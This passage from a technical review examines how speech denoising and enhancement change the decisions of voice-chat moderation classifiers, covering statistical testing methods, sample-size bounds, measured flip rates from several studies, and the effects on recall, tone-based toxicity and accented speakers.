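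When the decision changes on only a few clips, the result depends on which version of the test the team uses. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes a trial in which 6 patients changed in one direction and 16 in the other. The formula above gives a *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance) of 0.033, below the usual 0.05 limit. The exact version of the test gives 0.053, which is above it.

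Fagerland and colleagues prefer a compromise called the mid-*p* test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. It gives 0.035 for the same trial. They calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with a limit of 5%. The mid-*p* test stayed within the limit in every scenario. The exact test's rate never rose above 3.7%, so that test is stricter than necessary and misses more real differences.

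McNemar's test can show no significant difference even when many decisions change. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, 817 answers were damaged and 840 corrected, so the test would give a *z* of 0.57, although about one answer in six had changed. A team therefore needs both the test, to check whether processing does more harm than good, and the flip rate, to measure how many decisions it changes.

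### Clips from the same speaker

McNemar's test assumes that the clips are independent, but clips from one speaker tend to succeed or fail together. If 25 of the 70 lost clips came from one player who whispers, the test would count them as 25 separate pieces of evidence against the denoiser, when they are closer to one.

The remedy is to resample speakers instead of clips. With 200 speakers, a computer draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, so some speakers appear more than once and others not at all. It takes every clip from each chosen speaker and calculates the difference between the noisy and processed versions. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

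Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested how correlated errors affect confidence intervals for the difference between two speech recognisers. They simulated 3,000 utterances in groups of 30, with correlated errors within each group. At the strongest correlation they tried, 95% intervals from resampling single utterances contained the true difference 41.2% of the time. Resampling whole groups raised this to 95.9%. On real recordings, resampling whole groups made the intervals about 1.5 times wider for a set of conversations and about twice as wide for a set of meetings.

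Liu and Peng resampled whole conversations in the first set because people in a conversation talk about the same things. Players in one match may also use the same insults, with the same game sound in the background, so a moderation team may do better to resample whole matches.

### How many clips

Finding no flips in a test does not prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no flips in *n* independent clips is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound *U* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

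(1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05, so *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If processing flips no decisions in 100 clips, the true flip rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clips without a flip, based on Kaur's calculation for failures of AI models in general (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026). Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 2,995, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). If there is one flip, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 473 clips instead of 299.

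Small tests can provide very little information about rare failures. Kaur compares true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 trials without a failure is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so that result barely helps distinguish the two rates.

If the concern is missed harm, only harmful clips count towards these totals. A random sample of ordinary chat contains few of them, so the team has to collect them deliberately. Clips that the classifier misses in their clean version cannot become missed-harm flips, so the team also needs more harmful clips than the total. If the classifier catches 67.9% of violations, as Roblox's does in English, the team needs about 440 harmful clips to get 299 that the classifier flags in their clean version.

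The same arithmetic applies within each group of speakers or each kind of speech. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, applies the 3/*n* rule to patients of a particular age or sex. To show a rate below 1% for whispered speech, a moderation team needs 299 whispered clips. Checking many groups increases the risk that at least one bound is wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* suggests dividing the permitted error among the groups. With ten groups, each is allowed 0.5% instead of 5%, which raises the requirement to 528 clips per group.

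The clips must also be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an AI evaluation method that produced 54 results from 20 physical components, with no false alarms. The upper bound on the false alarm rate is 5.4% if all 54 results are treated as independent, but 13.9% if only the 20 components are. Resampling by speaker cannot correct for this when no clip flipped, because every resample also contains zero flips. The safest design uses one clip from each of 299 speakers.

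### Common mistakes

Real-time denoisers usually add a short delay, and removing pauses shortens a clip. If the platform then cuts the audio into windows, the cuts may land in different places, and that alone can flip a decision. To isolate the effect of the change in sound, the team should line up the versions and cut them at the same points. If the production system cuts audio after processing, the team should also add a run with the shifted cuts, because they are part of the real effect.

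Differences in loudness can also look like damage from denoising. Bedmutha and colleagues tested SenseVoiceSmall, a speech model that also labels sounds, on 200 clips of coughs, laughter and other non-speech sounds. Making the clips 6 decibels quieter changed 5.5% of its predictions. Seven predictions went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Making the clips 6 decibels louder changed only 1.5%, although the researchers reduced the boost for any clip that would have exceeded the maximum level. An extra run with the loudness matched shows how many predictions change because of volume alone.

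Another mistake is to choose settings using the test clips. Bedmutha and colleagues ran SenseVoiceSmall on several altered copies of each clip, combined the predictions by vote, and tried 256 combinations of copies. The best combination reached 72.5% accuracy on the clips used to choose it, a kind of result they label exploratory. When they chose the combination on four-fifths of the clips and tested it on the rest, accuracy was 70.5%. The same problem arises if a team uses the test results to pick a denoiser's strength or a classifier's threshold.

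A team can divide the speakers into separate groups before making any noisy copies. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) uses about half of its speech data for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for the final results. No speaker appears in more than one part, so all four versions of a recording stay together.

Ferrer and colleagues also advise against judging decisions by the equal error rate, a common metric in speech research. It is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate on the test data. That threshold moves with the scores, so the equal error rate stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

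Finally, the classifier's decision on a clean recording can itself be wrong. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Whisper's average word error rate was 50.7% even on the clean recordings, so some of the decisions based on those transcripts were wrong. If a decision stays the same after processing, the classifier may have made the same mistake both times. People should therefore label each clip by listening to the clean recording, without knowing what the classifier decided.

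## How often decisions change: the measured rates

No published study reports how often denoising speech changes a moderation classifier's decisions. The closest evidence comes from voice commands. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* reports that background noise changed 13.5% of a classifier's decisions, and that noise followed by denoising changed 31.8%. In other tasks, speech enhancement made emotion recognition more accurate in one study and has both helped and harmed the detection of fake speech.

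### Voice commands

Fela and Mowlaee started with 2,974 recordings of people speaking commands to a home assistant. Whisper transcribed each recording, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, assigned the transcript to one of 77 intents, such as booking a ticket or asking a factual question. They then made five altered versions of each recording and ran them through the same two models.

They made the first, noisy version by adding background noise at a tenth of the speech's power (10 decibels below it), and the second by denoising those clips with MetricGAN+. They made the third by adding another person's voice, as if from a loudspeaker in the room, at one to ten times the power of the user's speech, and the fourth by running those clips through a neural echo canceller. For the last, they simulated room reverberation and then reduced it with a standard algorithm.

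| Version of the recording | Flip rate with Whisper | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Flip rate with wav2vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation, then reduced | 10.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 32.0% |
| Noise | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 35.2% |
| Noise, then MetricGAN+ | 31.8% | 18.9% | 2.5% | 10.4% | 47.4% |
| Echo, then cancellation | 40.4% | 24.0% | 2.4% | 14.0% | 58.7% |
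| Echo | 83.6% | 58.4% | 2.5% | 22.7% | 85.3% |

The three middle columns break down the flips with Whisper. After MetricGAN+, 18.9% of decisions went from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, so accuracy was 16.4 percentage points lower than on the clean recordings. Noise alone lowered it by 4.2 points. An operator with only the noisy audio would therefore have lost about 12 points by denoising it. McNemar's test on the damaged decisions gives a *z* of about 20.7, which makes chance an implausible explanation.

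Untreated echo changed the most decisions because Whisper transcribed the voice from the loudspeaker instead of the user's. The loudspeaker voice was at least as loud as the user's, so the language model received a fluent transcript of an unrelated sentence. Cancellation halved the flip rate to 40.4%, which is still higher than the rate for noise and denoising. The test conditions were hard, since a player who wears headphones produces much less echo and a phone's loudspeaker is not always louder than its owner. However, the canceller had the advantage of an exact copy of the loudspeaker signal.

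The 10.8% figure for reverberation is harder to interpret because Fela and Mowlaee did not test untreated reverberant speech. The figure combines the effects of the room and the algorithm, and the algorithm may have helped. It does show that decisions can change even when the average word error rate barely does. Whisper's error rate was 51.7% on these clips and 50.7% on the clean ones. Some transcripts probably got better while others got worse.

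#### Other recognisers and language models

With the second recogniser, wav2vec2, the five versions ranked in the same order, but each produced more flips. Wav2vec2 made fewer word errors than Whisper on the clean recordings (38.8%), so accuracy on clean speech predicted stability poorly. Denoising raised the flip rate less for wav2vec2 (to 1.3 times the rate for untreated noise) than for Whisper (2.4 times), mainly because wav2vec2 already performed badly on the untreated noise.

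Decisions still flipped with a stronger language model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flip rate was 15.4% for noise and 29.4% after MetricGAN+, though the second figure covers only the 1,733 denoised clips with available results. A better language model can infer a misheard word from the words around it, but little useful context remains when the whole sentence has changed.

MetricGAN+ flipped decisions more often on short commands than on open questions. Decisions changed for 42.9% of commands about lists and 37.5% of those about alarms, compared with 29.2% of factual questions and 23.7% of questions about the weather. Fela and Mowlaee suggest that a short command often depends on a single keyword, while a longer request contains other clues to its meaning. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they compared topics rather than lengths. If it is right, the decision on a two-word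 insult would be more likely to flip than the decision on a long tirade.

#### What the rates can tell a moderation team

The experiment provides only limited evidence about moderation. It tested one denoiser, MetricGAN+, released in 2021, at one noise level, and all the noise and echo was simulated. Newer denoisers may do better. The experiment also did not run clean recordings through MetricGAN+, so it does not show how the denoiser affects them. In medical transcription, Chondhekar and colleagues found that MetricGAN+ added word errors even to clean recordings.

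The clean decisions were also wrong on at least a quarter of clips, since with untreated echo, 25.2% of decisions changed from a wrong answer, either to the right one or to another wrong one. A classifier that is unsure of its answers on clean speech is likely to change them easily, so a more accurate system might change fewer decisions.

Moderation also has only two possible outcomes, flagged and passed, so many of the flips in this experiment would disappear. For example, if denoising changes the intent from a film request to a greeting, a moderation classifier would pass both. The 31.8% rate is therefore a poor estimate for moderation. It is probably too high for ordinary chat, most of which is harmless before and after processing. The rate among harmful clips could be quite different, because losing a single word can remove the whole violation.

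Fela and Mowlaee do not report running the clean recordings twice. Variation between identical runs, which reached 8.3% in one text task, could explain much of the 10.8% for reverberation, but not the gap between 13.5% and 31.8%.

### Emotion and tone of voice

Tests on emotion recognition are relevant to direct audio classifiers, which also respond to tone of voice. *Toxic Speech and Speech Emotions* compared models for toxic speech detection and emotion recognition, and concluded that emotion recognition could contribute to content moderation.

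The best evidence for enhancement comes from *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI*. Researchers who film the vocal tract with an MRI scanner have to record speech over the scanner's loud noise. The study ran such recordings through three enhancers, Denoiser, which filters the sound as it arrives, and the newer PASE and RE-USE. One collection contained 2,304 recordings of ten actors speaking sentences in a neutral, angry, happy or sad voice. The study used an existing emotion classifier to identify which of the four each recording was, and three speech recognisers to transcribe them.

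| Measure | Before enhancement | Denoiser | PASE | RE-USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions classified correctly | 51.8% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 59.1% |
| Word error rate, Qwen3-ASR | 6.1% | 9.6% | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| Word error rate, Whisper | 30.7% | 34.3% | 25.9% | 28.7% |
| Word error rate, Cohere | 21.6% | 29.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% |

All three enhancers improved emotion recognition. The gain from RE-USE was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 11.8. The interval for PASE just includes zero. Sad speech benefited most. RE-USE raised its F1 score from 29.4 to 44.9 out of 100.

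Denoiser helped the emotion classifier but made all three speech recognisers less accurate on the same recordings. A platform that ran both kinds of moderation classifier behind one denoiser could see its direct audio classifier improve and its transcript-based one get worse. The differences in word error rate are uncertain because there were only ten speakers. However, in a wider test with five collections of scanner recordings and three recognisers, Denoiser also raised the word error rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points. RE-USE lowered it in 11. PASE had roughly halved word errors in its developers' own test, but here it raised the rate in nine comparisons and lowered it in five.

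Denoiser also raised word error rates more for people whose first language was not English. In a collection with 75 speakers, Whisper's word error rate was 4.4 points higher for these speakers than for native English speakers before denoising and 7.7 points higher after it. The gap also widened with the other two recognisers, from 4.5 to 6.6 points and from 2.7 to 6.9. The study gives no confidence intervals for these gaps.

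Enhancement also changed the accuracy of age estimates, and the effect depended on the combination of enhancer and classifier. For adults aged 18 to 59, one age estimator had an average error of 7.3 years before enhancement, 5.6 after Denoiser and 8.2 after PASE. A second estimator's average error fell from 9.0 years to between 6.3 and 7.2 with each of the three enhancers.

These results come from unusual audio. Scanner noise is louder and more regular than the noise in most homes, and the actors' recordings had already gone through noise cancellation once. The results are also changes in accuracy, which do not show how many decisions changed.

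*When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), another study of tone of voice, found less favourable results when it tested sarcasm detection on 1,202 English and 2,705 Chinese clips. Enhancing the clips with MossFormerGAN raised their predicted quality but generally lowered the detectors' F1 scores, most of all in English. The detectors raised fewer false alarms but missed more sarcasm. If a moderation classifier responded in the same way, denoising would make it miss harmful clips it would otherwise have flagged, while appearing to make it more precise.

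In *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025), denoising clinical recordings before disguising the speaker's voice did not consistently improve the detection of suicide risk. According to the study, the denoiser may have removed useful information, and its output may have interfered with the software that disguised the voice. Platforms also run several preprocessing steps in a row. In *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026), Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues found that applying denoising, loudness adjustment, Opus compression and voice activity detection in sequence lowered the F1 score for one type of stutter from 0.638 to 0.465.

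Replacing the classifier may not help. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026) found that preprocessing audio with enhancers had broadly similar effects on three quite different detectors of Alzheimer's disease.

### Fake speech

Fake-speech detectors are direct audio classifiers that decide whether a recording contains a real or synthetic voice. But they depend on faint traces left by speech synthesis, which moderation classifiers do not need. Researchers have tested how speech enhancement affects these detectors more often than they have for moderation classifiers, with contradictory results.

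#### A commercial enhancer that helped

Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors on audio with 18 kinds of damage, including noise, echo, filtering and compression. On undamaged audio, nine of the ten classified more than 98% of clips correctly. Running the damaged clips through Adobe's commercial enhancer before detection raised accuracy, most clearly for noise and MP3 compression and more modestly for the other kinds of damage, though the same enhancer had made transcripts of noisy speech worse in the tests of PASE.

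The method probably makes the enhancer look better than it would in use, because Li and colleagues calculated accuracy at the equal-error threshold, which moves with the scores. An operator with a fixed threshold would also see any flips caused by a general shift in the scores. The genuine clips all came from one speaker, and the researchers did not report what the enhancer did to undamaged audio.

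In the same study, most detectors performed well on noisy audio but badly on compressed audio. The Opus codec impaired them even at 256 kilobits per second, more than ten times the rate recommended for speech in calls. Adding an echo with a delay of a tenth of a second left the sound quality high but reduced the accuracy of a detector based on the speech model Wave2Vec2 from 98.7% to 55.8%. The accuracy of a detector based on Whisper fell only from 99.4% to 90%. Testing only the denoiser leaves out compression, which may matter more.

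#### Better sound, worse detection

In *Investigating the Impact of Speech Enhancement on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Anacin, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) compared MetricGAN+ with an older enhancer, SEGAN. They added cafeteria noise or babble (many people talking at once) to a standard test set, enhanced the result and ran it through a detector trained only on clean speech. The table gives the detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally likely. On clean speech it was 1.4%. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the noise is as powerful as the speech, and at 20 decibels it has a hundredth of the speech's power.

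| Speech above noise | Cafeteria, untreated | Cafeteria, SEGAN | Cafeteria, MetricGAN+ | Babble, untreated | Babble, SEGAN | Babble, MetricGAN+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 42.6% | 14.0% | 40.4% | 32.4% | 15.2% | 42.8% |
| 5 dB | 36.8% | 11.9% | 23.2% | 28.4% | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| 10 dB | 12.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 20.1% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 15 dB | 7.9% | 6.6% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| 20 dB | 2.8% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 3.6% |

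MetricGAN+ had higher speech quality scores than SEGAN at every noise level, but SEGAN gave the lower error rate at every level from 0 to 15 decibels. (The paper's abstract mistakenly credits MetricGAN+ with the lowest error rate.) In half of the ten conditions, MetricGAN+ gave a higher error rate than no treatment. Anacin and colleagues suggest that, along with the noise, it removed traces the detector needed.

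SEGAN greatly reduced errors in heavy noise but increased them in light noise. In cafeteria noise, it cut the error rate from 42.6% to 14.0% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels but raised it from 2.8% to 5.9% at 20 decibels. A platform that applied it to every clip would help users in loud rooms but make more errors on clips from users in quiet ones.

#### Genuine speech taken for fake

The largest change in any of these studies comes from speech restoration, a generative form of enhancement that rebuilds a damaged recording. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) ran human recordings of 2,575 audiobook sentences, and synthetic versions of the same sentences, through a restoration model called Sidon. Their detector had correctly classified about 98% of unrestored clips from the same collection, but it accepted only 11.8% of the restored human recordings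 as genuine because it had learned to treat signs of processing as signs of a fake.

At their original thresholds, two versions of the detector each accepted only 11.8% of genuine clips restored with Sidon. A shift in scores explains part of this. One version had an equal error rate of 17% on the restored clips, so a new threshold would have corrected most of its mistakes. The other, trained on more varied data, had an equal error rate of 38%, so no threshold would have worked well. When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues added restored speech to the training data, the detector accepted 88% of restored genuine clips. Training on speech altered to sound breathy or creaky had not prepared it for restored speech.

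Making a tenth of a genuine clip breathy or creaky raised the detector's estimate that the clip was fake by more than five points in only 1.2% of clips. Converting half of the clip raised it by that much in 17.7% of clips, although this share varied widely between training runs.

### The tests closest to moderation

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a moderation system that combines a direct audio classifier, a transcript-based classifier, and rules that take account of the speaker's voice. They tested it and several general audio models with background noise and with overlapping speakers, and every system became less accurate. They did not test denoising or any other enhancement. Much of the speech in their benchmark is synthetic, so it lacks the damage that phones and networks cause in real voice chat.

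*AudioJudge* (2025) reports the one set of flip rates for a model that makes decisions directly from audio, although the task is far from moderation. GPT-4o-Audio compared spoken answers from chatbots and picked the better one or declared a tie. With white noise almost as powerful as the speech, 7% to 27% of its decisions changed, depending on the type of decision. Ties changed most often, as expected for cases near a boundary. Again, the study tested noisy audio without enhancement.

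Anyone could begin to fill the gap in measured rates with Roblox's *voice safety classifier v3*. The main difficulty is finding enough clean recordings of harmful speech. Because the model was trained on voice chat, results on studio recordings might also reflect the difference between clean speech and its training data.

### Why the results disagree

| Task | Processing | Measure | Result | Study |
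|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of voice commands | MetricGAN+ on noisy speech | Flip rate | 31.8%, against 13.5% for noise alone | *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* |
| Intent of voice commands | Echo cancellation | Flip rate | 40.4%, against 83.6% for untreated echo | *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* |
| Emotion | RE-USE on scanner recordings | Accuracy | Rose from 51.8% to 59.1% | *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* |
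| Transcription of the same recordings | Denoiser | Word error rate | Rose with all three recognisers | *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* |
| Sarcasm | MossFormerGAN | F1 score | Generally fell, with more misses | *When Models Hear What They Expect* |
| Fake speech | Adobe's enhancer on damaged audio | Accuracy, with a new threshold each time | Rose, most for noise and MP3 | Li and colleagues |
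| Fake speech, heavy cafeteria noise | SEGAN | Equal error rate | Fell from 42.6% to 14.0% | Anacin and colleagues |
| Fake speech, light cafeteria noise | SEGAN | Equal error rate | Rose from 2.8% to 5.9% | Anacin and colleagues |
| Fake speech, genuine clips only | Sidon restoration | Share accepted as genuine | 11.8%, or 88% after training on restored speech | Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues |

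Much of the disagreement comes from how much the noise had already hurt the classifier. In the voice command experiment, noise had lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so even a perfect denoiser could have gained no more than that, while an imperfect one could have lowered accuracy by much more. In heavy cafeteria noise, the fake-speech detector was close to guessing, so almost any improvement in the signal was worth some distortion.

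The task matters because different tasks rely on different parts of the sound. A command recogniser needs short, faint consonants, which denoisers easily remove. Emotion shows in pitch, loudness and rhythm over a whole sentence, and these probably survive the loss of a few consonants. This would explain how Denoiser could improve emotion recognition but worsen transcription on the same recordings. Moderation needs both kinds of information, and the balance depends on the category. Profanity is mostly a matter of words, while harassment can also depend on tone.

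The extreme result for restored speech came from the detector's training data. Once that data included the restoration model's output, the detector's acceptance of genuine clips rose from 11.8% to 88%, with no change to the restoration model. A flip rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of preprocessing and classifier. A published rate for MetricGAN+ is a poor guide to how often it will change the decisions of a classifier trained on denoised speech.

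The studies also measured different things. Fela and Mowlaee compared each decision with the one on the clean recording, counting every change, even from one wrong answer to another. The emotion study compared accuracy before and after enhancement, so newly correct decisions offset newly wrong ones. Li and colleagues and Anacin and colleagues in effect chose a new threshold for every condition, which hides decision changes caused by shifted scores. By that measure, one detector that rejected 88% of restored human speech would have had an error rate of only 17%.

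## What changed decisions do to moderation

A flip rate counts every changed decision equally. Most speech on a platform is harmless, so the overall rate mostly reflects what processing does to harmless clips. A denoiser can therefore make a classifier miss a large share of the harmful clips it used to catch, even if few decisions change overall.

### One flip rate, several outcomes

Suppose a platform scores 1,000,000 clips, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 8,000 of the harmful clips and wrongly flags 9,900 harmless ones. It classifies 988,100 clips correctly, an accuracy of 98.81%.

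The platform then adds a denoiser, which changes the classifier's decision on 1% of all clips, or 10,000. Of these, 2,000 are harmful clips that the classifier used to flag and now passes. The other 8,000 are harmless. Half of them go from passed to flagged and half from flagged to passed, so the number of false flags stays at 9,900. Accuracy falls only to 98.61%, but the share of harmful clips caught falls from 80% to 60%.

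The same 10,000 flips could have had quite different effects:

| Which clips flip | Harm caught | False flags | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before processing) | 80% | 9,900 | 44.7% | 98.81% |
| 2,000 caught harmful clips; 8,000 harmless clips, half each way | 60% | 9,900 | 37.7% | 98.61% |
| 10,000 harmless clips, half each way | 80% | 9,900 | 44.7% | 98.81% |
| 10,000 harmless clips, all from passed to flagged | 80% | 19,900 | 28.7% | 97.81% |
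| 2,000 missed harmful clips, now caught; 8,000 false flags, now cleared | 100% | 1,900 | 84.0% | 99.81% |

If all the changed decisions involve harmless clips and the changes balance out, the denoiser does almost no damage overall, although it causes 5,000 clips to be wrongly flagged that were not before. The last row is an ideal case that no real denoiser is likely to achieve.

Differences this large occur in other fields. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of shrinking a language model by removing some of its internal connections. Both changed nearly the same share of answers to mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

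An overall flip rate does set a limit on the damage. Processing cannot lose more harmful clips than it flips, so

fall in the share of harm caught ≤ flip rate / share of clips that are harmful.

When 1% of clips are harmful, recall (the share of harmful clips caught) could fall to zero even if the flip rate is only 1%. To guarantee that recall falls by no more than 5 percentage points, the flip rate would have to be at most 0.05%, or one clip in 2,000. If a classifier caught 8,000 harmful clips in a set of one million, and processing made it miss all of them but changed no other decisions, the flip rate would be only 0.8% and accuracy would still be 98.01%.

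A team can estimate the damage by multiplying the separate flip rates for harmful and harmless clips by the number of each on the platform. In the example, 20% of harmful clips and 0.8% of harmless clips flip. The denoiser flips 1% of clips on the platform, but it would flip 10.4% of clips in a test set with equal numbers of each. Both figures are correct, but a team can compare them only if it knows what share of the clips was harmful in each case.

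### What the team and the users would notice

After the denoiser is added, flags fall from 17,900 to 15,900, and the share that are correct falls from 45% to 38%. A team that looked only at the number of flags might conclude that users' behaviour had improved. The 2,000 harmful clips that now pass do not appear in the moderation records unless somebody reports them.

Changes in which harmless clips get flagged affect people even when the total number of false flags stays the same. In the example, 4,000 harmless clips lose their flags and 4,000 others gain them. A player who is warned over a newly flagged clip does not benefit from another player's clip losing its flag.

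How much a missed clip matters depends on what the platform does with a flag. Suppose it acts against a player after three flags, and a player makes five harmful remarks. If the classifier catches each remark with a probability of 80%, the player reaches three flags 94% of the time. At 60%, this falls to 68%, though a platform that acts on a single flag would still catch the player 99% of the time. These figures hold only if the classifier's chance of catching one remark doesn't depend on whether it caught the others. But the same voice, phone and room affect all five, so the classifier could miss every remark from a player whose speech the denoiser damages. It also has only one chance to catch someone who makes a single threat.

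### Harm carried by tone

Processing that leaves every word intact can still remove a violation if the harm lies in how the speaker says them. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToxiAlert-Bench, a collection of 32,561 English clips for testing whether classifiers can detect such speech. About half the clips are toxic, and annotators recorded whether the toxicity came from the words, the tone of voice or both.

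| Kind of toxicity | Words only | Tone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 93 | 2,355 | 376 |
| Horror | 288 | 2,448 | 131 |
| Sexual content | 1,064 | 1,925 | 37 |
| Threats | 116 | not used | 92 |
| Personal abuse | 301 | not used | 324 |
| Racial discrimination | 432 | not used | 130 |
| All toxic clips, including other kinds | 6,953 | 6,728 | 2,551 |

Of the toxic clips, 41% are toxic only because of their tone, but this share mostly reflects how Ba and colleagues built the collection. They had GPT-4o write harmlessly worded sentences and used a speech synthesiser to read them in voices chosen to sound sarcastic, frightening or suggestive, which produced 6,408 toxic clips. If all of these are toxic in tone only, as intended, that leaves only about 320 such clips among the 9,824 toxic clips from real recordings, or 3%. In another 26% of the real toxic clips, tone added to the harm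 in the words.

The real recordings include audiobooks, celebrity interviews and a television comedy, so the shares in voice chat may differ. The collection's definition of toxicity is also broad enough to include sarcastic remarks and ghost stories, which many platforms would allow.

Ba and colleagues trained a direct audio classifier on the collection. Among clips that were harmful only in tone, it correctly identified 91.6% of the sarcastic ones, 97.6% of the horror ones and 98.1% of the sexual ones. It would probably do worse on real speech, since nearly all of these clips came from the same synthesiser as the training clips. General audio models hardly used tone. Asked to identify the source of the harm, GPT-4o Audio scored an F1 of 0.3 out of 100 for tone and 27.3 for words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.6 and 42.7. Newer models may do better.

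Removing a cue from the audio affects a classifier's decisions only if the classifier uses that cue. For example, if a denoiser flattens a speaker's tone, a classifier that relies on tone could miss a violation. Ba and colleagues did not test denoised audio, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Research on emotion recognition offers some indirect evidence. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that denoising clips from the comedy *Friends*, one of the sources of ToxiAlert-Bench, made all the acoustic models it tested worse at recognising emotions. The paper suggests that the denoiser removed subtle non-verbal vocal sounds. *Interspeech 2021 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2021), which describes a competition for denoisers, warned that many denoisers suppress quiet emotional sounds, so the competition's test clips included laughter, crying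 and yelling.

Enhancement improved emotion recognition on the MRI recordings, probably because they were much noisier. For moderation, denoising may therefore be riskiest on audio from quiet rooms, where it can still remove a sob, a moan or a mocking laugh. Ba and colleagues point out that moaning can convey sexual content without words, so a text classifier would not catch it either.

### What sound adds to a transcript

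A classifier that gains more from the sound of speech could also lose more when processing changes that sound. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in moderation of videos and live streams at TikTok. One version of their system received an automatic transcript and contextual information about the post. Two other versions received the audio in place of the transcript.

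The tests used about 45,500 samples for sexual violations, of which 12% broke the rules, and about 117,400 for violence, of which 8% did. The samples came from three months of posts in more than 100 languages, and at least three people labelled each one.

The results combine precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful content flagged. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Plotting the two at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarises performance on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that flagged at random would score about 0.12 for sexual violations and 0.08 for violence.

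| Input | Sexual violations (95% interval) | Violence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402–0.495) | 0.559 (0.520–0.599) |
| Audio, with the rest of the model unchanged | 0.488 (0.442–0.534) | 0.562 (0.525–0.602) |
| Audio, with the whole model retrained | 0.554 (0.509–0.599) | 0.580 (0.542–0.619) |

Audio helped most with sexual violations, where the fully retrained system scored 0.107 higher than the transcript system. Replacing the transcript with audio accounts for 0.041 of that gain, and retraining the whole model accounts for the rest. For violence, the gain was only 0.021, and the intervals overlap so much that it may be due to chance. Ye and colleagues caution that they did not separate the benefit of tone and other sounds from the benefit of avoiding transcription errors.

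Processing could plausibly hurt direct classifiers for sexual content more than those for violence, but the study did not test this because it did not compare processed and unprocessed audio. The 0.107 is also not an estimate of the possible loss, since a denoiser rarely removes everything that a transcript leaves out.

Another of the team's experiments shows that transcription accuracy is a poor guide to moderation performance. They trained two versions of the model with the same total training budget but different mixtures of tasks. The version trained more heavily on transcription had an error rate of 20.3% on multilingual speech, against 29.9% for the other. But it did worse at moderation, scoring 0.459 on sexual violations and 0.517 on violence, against 0.565 and 0.580 for the other. Choosing a denoiser because it gives the fewest transcription errors could likewise make moderation worse.

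### Short slurs and threats

Denoising changed decisions on short voice commands more often than on longer requests. The same may be true of short slurs and threats, but this is an inference that no study has tested. If "I'll kill you" is transcribed as "I'll call you", the text no longer contains a threat for a classifier to flag. A classifier can still recognise a longer threat without that one word if the speaker also describes a knife and gives an address.

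The voice command results may understate the risk to single words. Fela and Mowlaee note that a speaker's intent is often still clear when a name is misheard. For example, a request to book a ticket is still recognisable if the recogniser gets the city wrong. But a slur is often a single word, and so is the name that makes a remark a threat against a particular person.

The effect is probably smaller for some threats. People often shout them, and loud speech stands out from the noise, so a denoiser removes less of it. Direct classifiers may also be able to use tone as a second cue. In ToxiAlert-Bench, tone added to the harm in 44% of threats and 52% of personal abuse, but in only 23% of racial discrimination. Preprocessing therefore probably affects quietly spoken racial slurs more than shouted threats.

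A misheard word can also turn a harmless phrase into a harmful one. This should be rarer per clip than the reverse, because most possible sentences are harmless. But there are so many harmless clips that even a low rate of change produces many false flags. In the worked example, the 4,000 newly flagged harmless clips are only 0.4% of the harmless clips that the classifier used to pass.

### Accents and groups

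An average can hide a much larger loss for one group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 harmful clips come from speakers with a particular accent, and that these speakers account for half of the 2,000 missed-harm flips. The share of harmful clips caught then falls from 80% to 30% for that group and to 67.5% for the other speakers. The people whom the accented speakers insult or threaten lose protection, and they may often belong to the same community as those speakers.

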